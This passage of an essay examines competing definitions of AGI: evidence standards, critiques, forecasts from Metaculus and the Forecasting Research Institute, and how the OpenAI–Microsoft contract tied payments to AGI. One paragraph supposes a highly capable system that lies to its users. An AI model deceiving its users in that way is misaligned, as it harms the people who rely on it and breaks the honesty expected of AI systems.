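Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, each harder to meet than the last, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The first is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second level includes expert problem-solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models had reached the first two levels and that few people reach the third.

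In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this lowers the original standard, which they take to include reliable performance in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. Companies can train a model for a particular test, and it may then fail when conditions change slightly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can have different causes. In one experiment, models often classified news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

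The point about reliability is good, and Astra's uneven results fit it. The appeal to history is weaker. Goertzel and Pennachin did mention autonomy in 2007. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition from that year, which is based only on an agent's results, so it can't support a complaint about definitions that rely on behaviour.

In comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of ready-made answers could pass any written test without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. That possibility is a reason to demand more evidence from machines than from people, but it doesn't show that no evidence would be enough. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if she knows that the shop also stocks convincing fakes.

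Will Conner objected that the oracle example is only an assertion that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. He suggested that a general intelligence may have to form new goals in new situations. Intermediate goals, which don't require goal autonomy, might be enough for that. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet accuse people who want it to include physical skills of a bias towards humans.

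In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the argument to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself and to a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

In *Nature*, Chen and colleagues treat the speed of learning as irrelevant to whether a system is generally intelligent, while ARC Prize makes it part of the definition. A model that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each skill could be AGI for Chen and colleagues but not for ARC Prize.

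### Forecasts

Forecasts of AGI can be years apart because they predict different events. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI.

The weak version requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous sentences, do well in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American school exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger version requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

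The details of a definition can matter as much as its overall standard. The weak version requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet could fail that condition even if it was excellent at mathematics.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a different standard, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

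The dates would be later without the condition. A forecaster who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which she thought AGI more likely than not would be after 2050.

The definitions explain only part of the gap between 2032 and 2050. "Every occupation" is a very demanding standard, but the institute's definition doesn't require the physical skill needed to build a model car. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus but the institute chooses its panel. A panel of sceptics would give later dates under any definition. To measure the effect of the definition alone, someone would have to ask the same people about both standards at the same time. The two Metaculus questions come closer to this because they share a site and probably many forecasters. Their dates are about four years apart.

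Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, cites economists who say that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if explosive growth is coming, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. That would test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, but a machine could meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI without transforming it.

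### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft, its main investor, had a licence that covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have limited Microsoft's access by declaring that it had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits.

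OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Until the panel did so, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

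A panel makes it clear who decides, but the panel still needs a standard. The charter's definition doesn't specify, for instance, whether "most" work means 51 per cent or 95 per cent, so two panels could apply it honestly and disagree.

In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, leaving little reason to argue about whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, so Brockman's announcement in September could not end them. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accordingly lists Amazon's cloud service alongside Microsoft's.

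The term is becoming more common in other legal documents. Caporal, in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, counts 29 companies that have used AGI-related language in filings with the US securities regulator since January 2023, 21 of which started after June 2025. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk. An investor who relied on such a statement might later want to know exactly what the company meant.

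### Self-awareness and ethics as contract terms

A definition of AGI used as a contractual trigger has to work even when the two sides want different answers. The financial standard was fairly good for this because accountants can check profits, although a company could earn 100 billion dollars from narrow products.

Self-awareness would work badly as a contract trigger. If it meant subjective experience, a panel would have no agreed test, and the trigger might never take effect. If it meant having any self-model at all, a robot that tracked its own position might qualify. A contract could instead require the system's confidence to match its success rate on a hidden set of questions. A panel could check that, but OpenAI would control the training and could improve or neglect the system's self-monitoring depending on whether it wanted to end an obligation.

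Suppose Microsoft's original licence, which excluded AGI, had made ethical behaviour part of the definition. A system that outperformed people at every job but lied to its users would not have counted as AGI, so Microsoft could have kept selling it. A well-behaved system with the same abilities would have been excluded. If the exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of ordinary commerce, the ethical requirement would have undermined it by exempting those that behaved badly.

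A contract could include ethical reasoning in its definition of AGI and specify a test for it, but each side could then hire ethicists to dispute the results. It would be simpler to make good behaviour a separate condition of release, by forbidding either company to sell a system that failed certain safety tests, whether or not it was AGI.

### Alternatives to one verdict

One alternative is to publish a separate score for each property, as *A Definition of AGI* does for ten cognitive abilities, although someone still has to choose the tests. With separate scores, a buyer who needs a system to work overnight could look at its operational autonomy, and a hospital could also check its ethical reasoning. ARC Prize has similarly promised to report results from both harnesses.

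Another way to define AGI is to name a concrete milestone, such as Cotra's self-sufficient AI population. Older milestones were less precise. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Developers can prepare for a fixed milestone. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a Turing-AGI Test in which a judge can design any task and doesn't reveal it in advance. That makes preparation harder, but the result depends on which tasks the judge chooses.

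People could also stop using the term. Shortly before Astra's release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called AGI an extremely vaguely defined term, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"). The same article reports that Anthropic prefers to discuss "powerful AI" and its risks. Microsoft and OpenAI went further and changed their contract to tie the payments to calendar dates instead of AGI.

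A contract can drop the word because a date can replace it. In public debate, people may just have the same argument about another word. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, without naming a model, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. They could have agreed about every fact and still disagreed about whether to call AI superintelligent, because Musk was judging it by its greatest achievement and LeCun by an ordinary skill it lacked.
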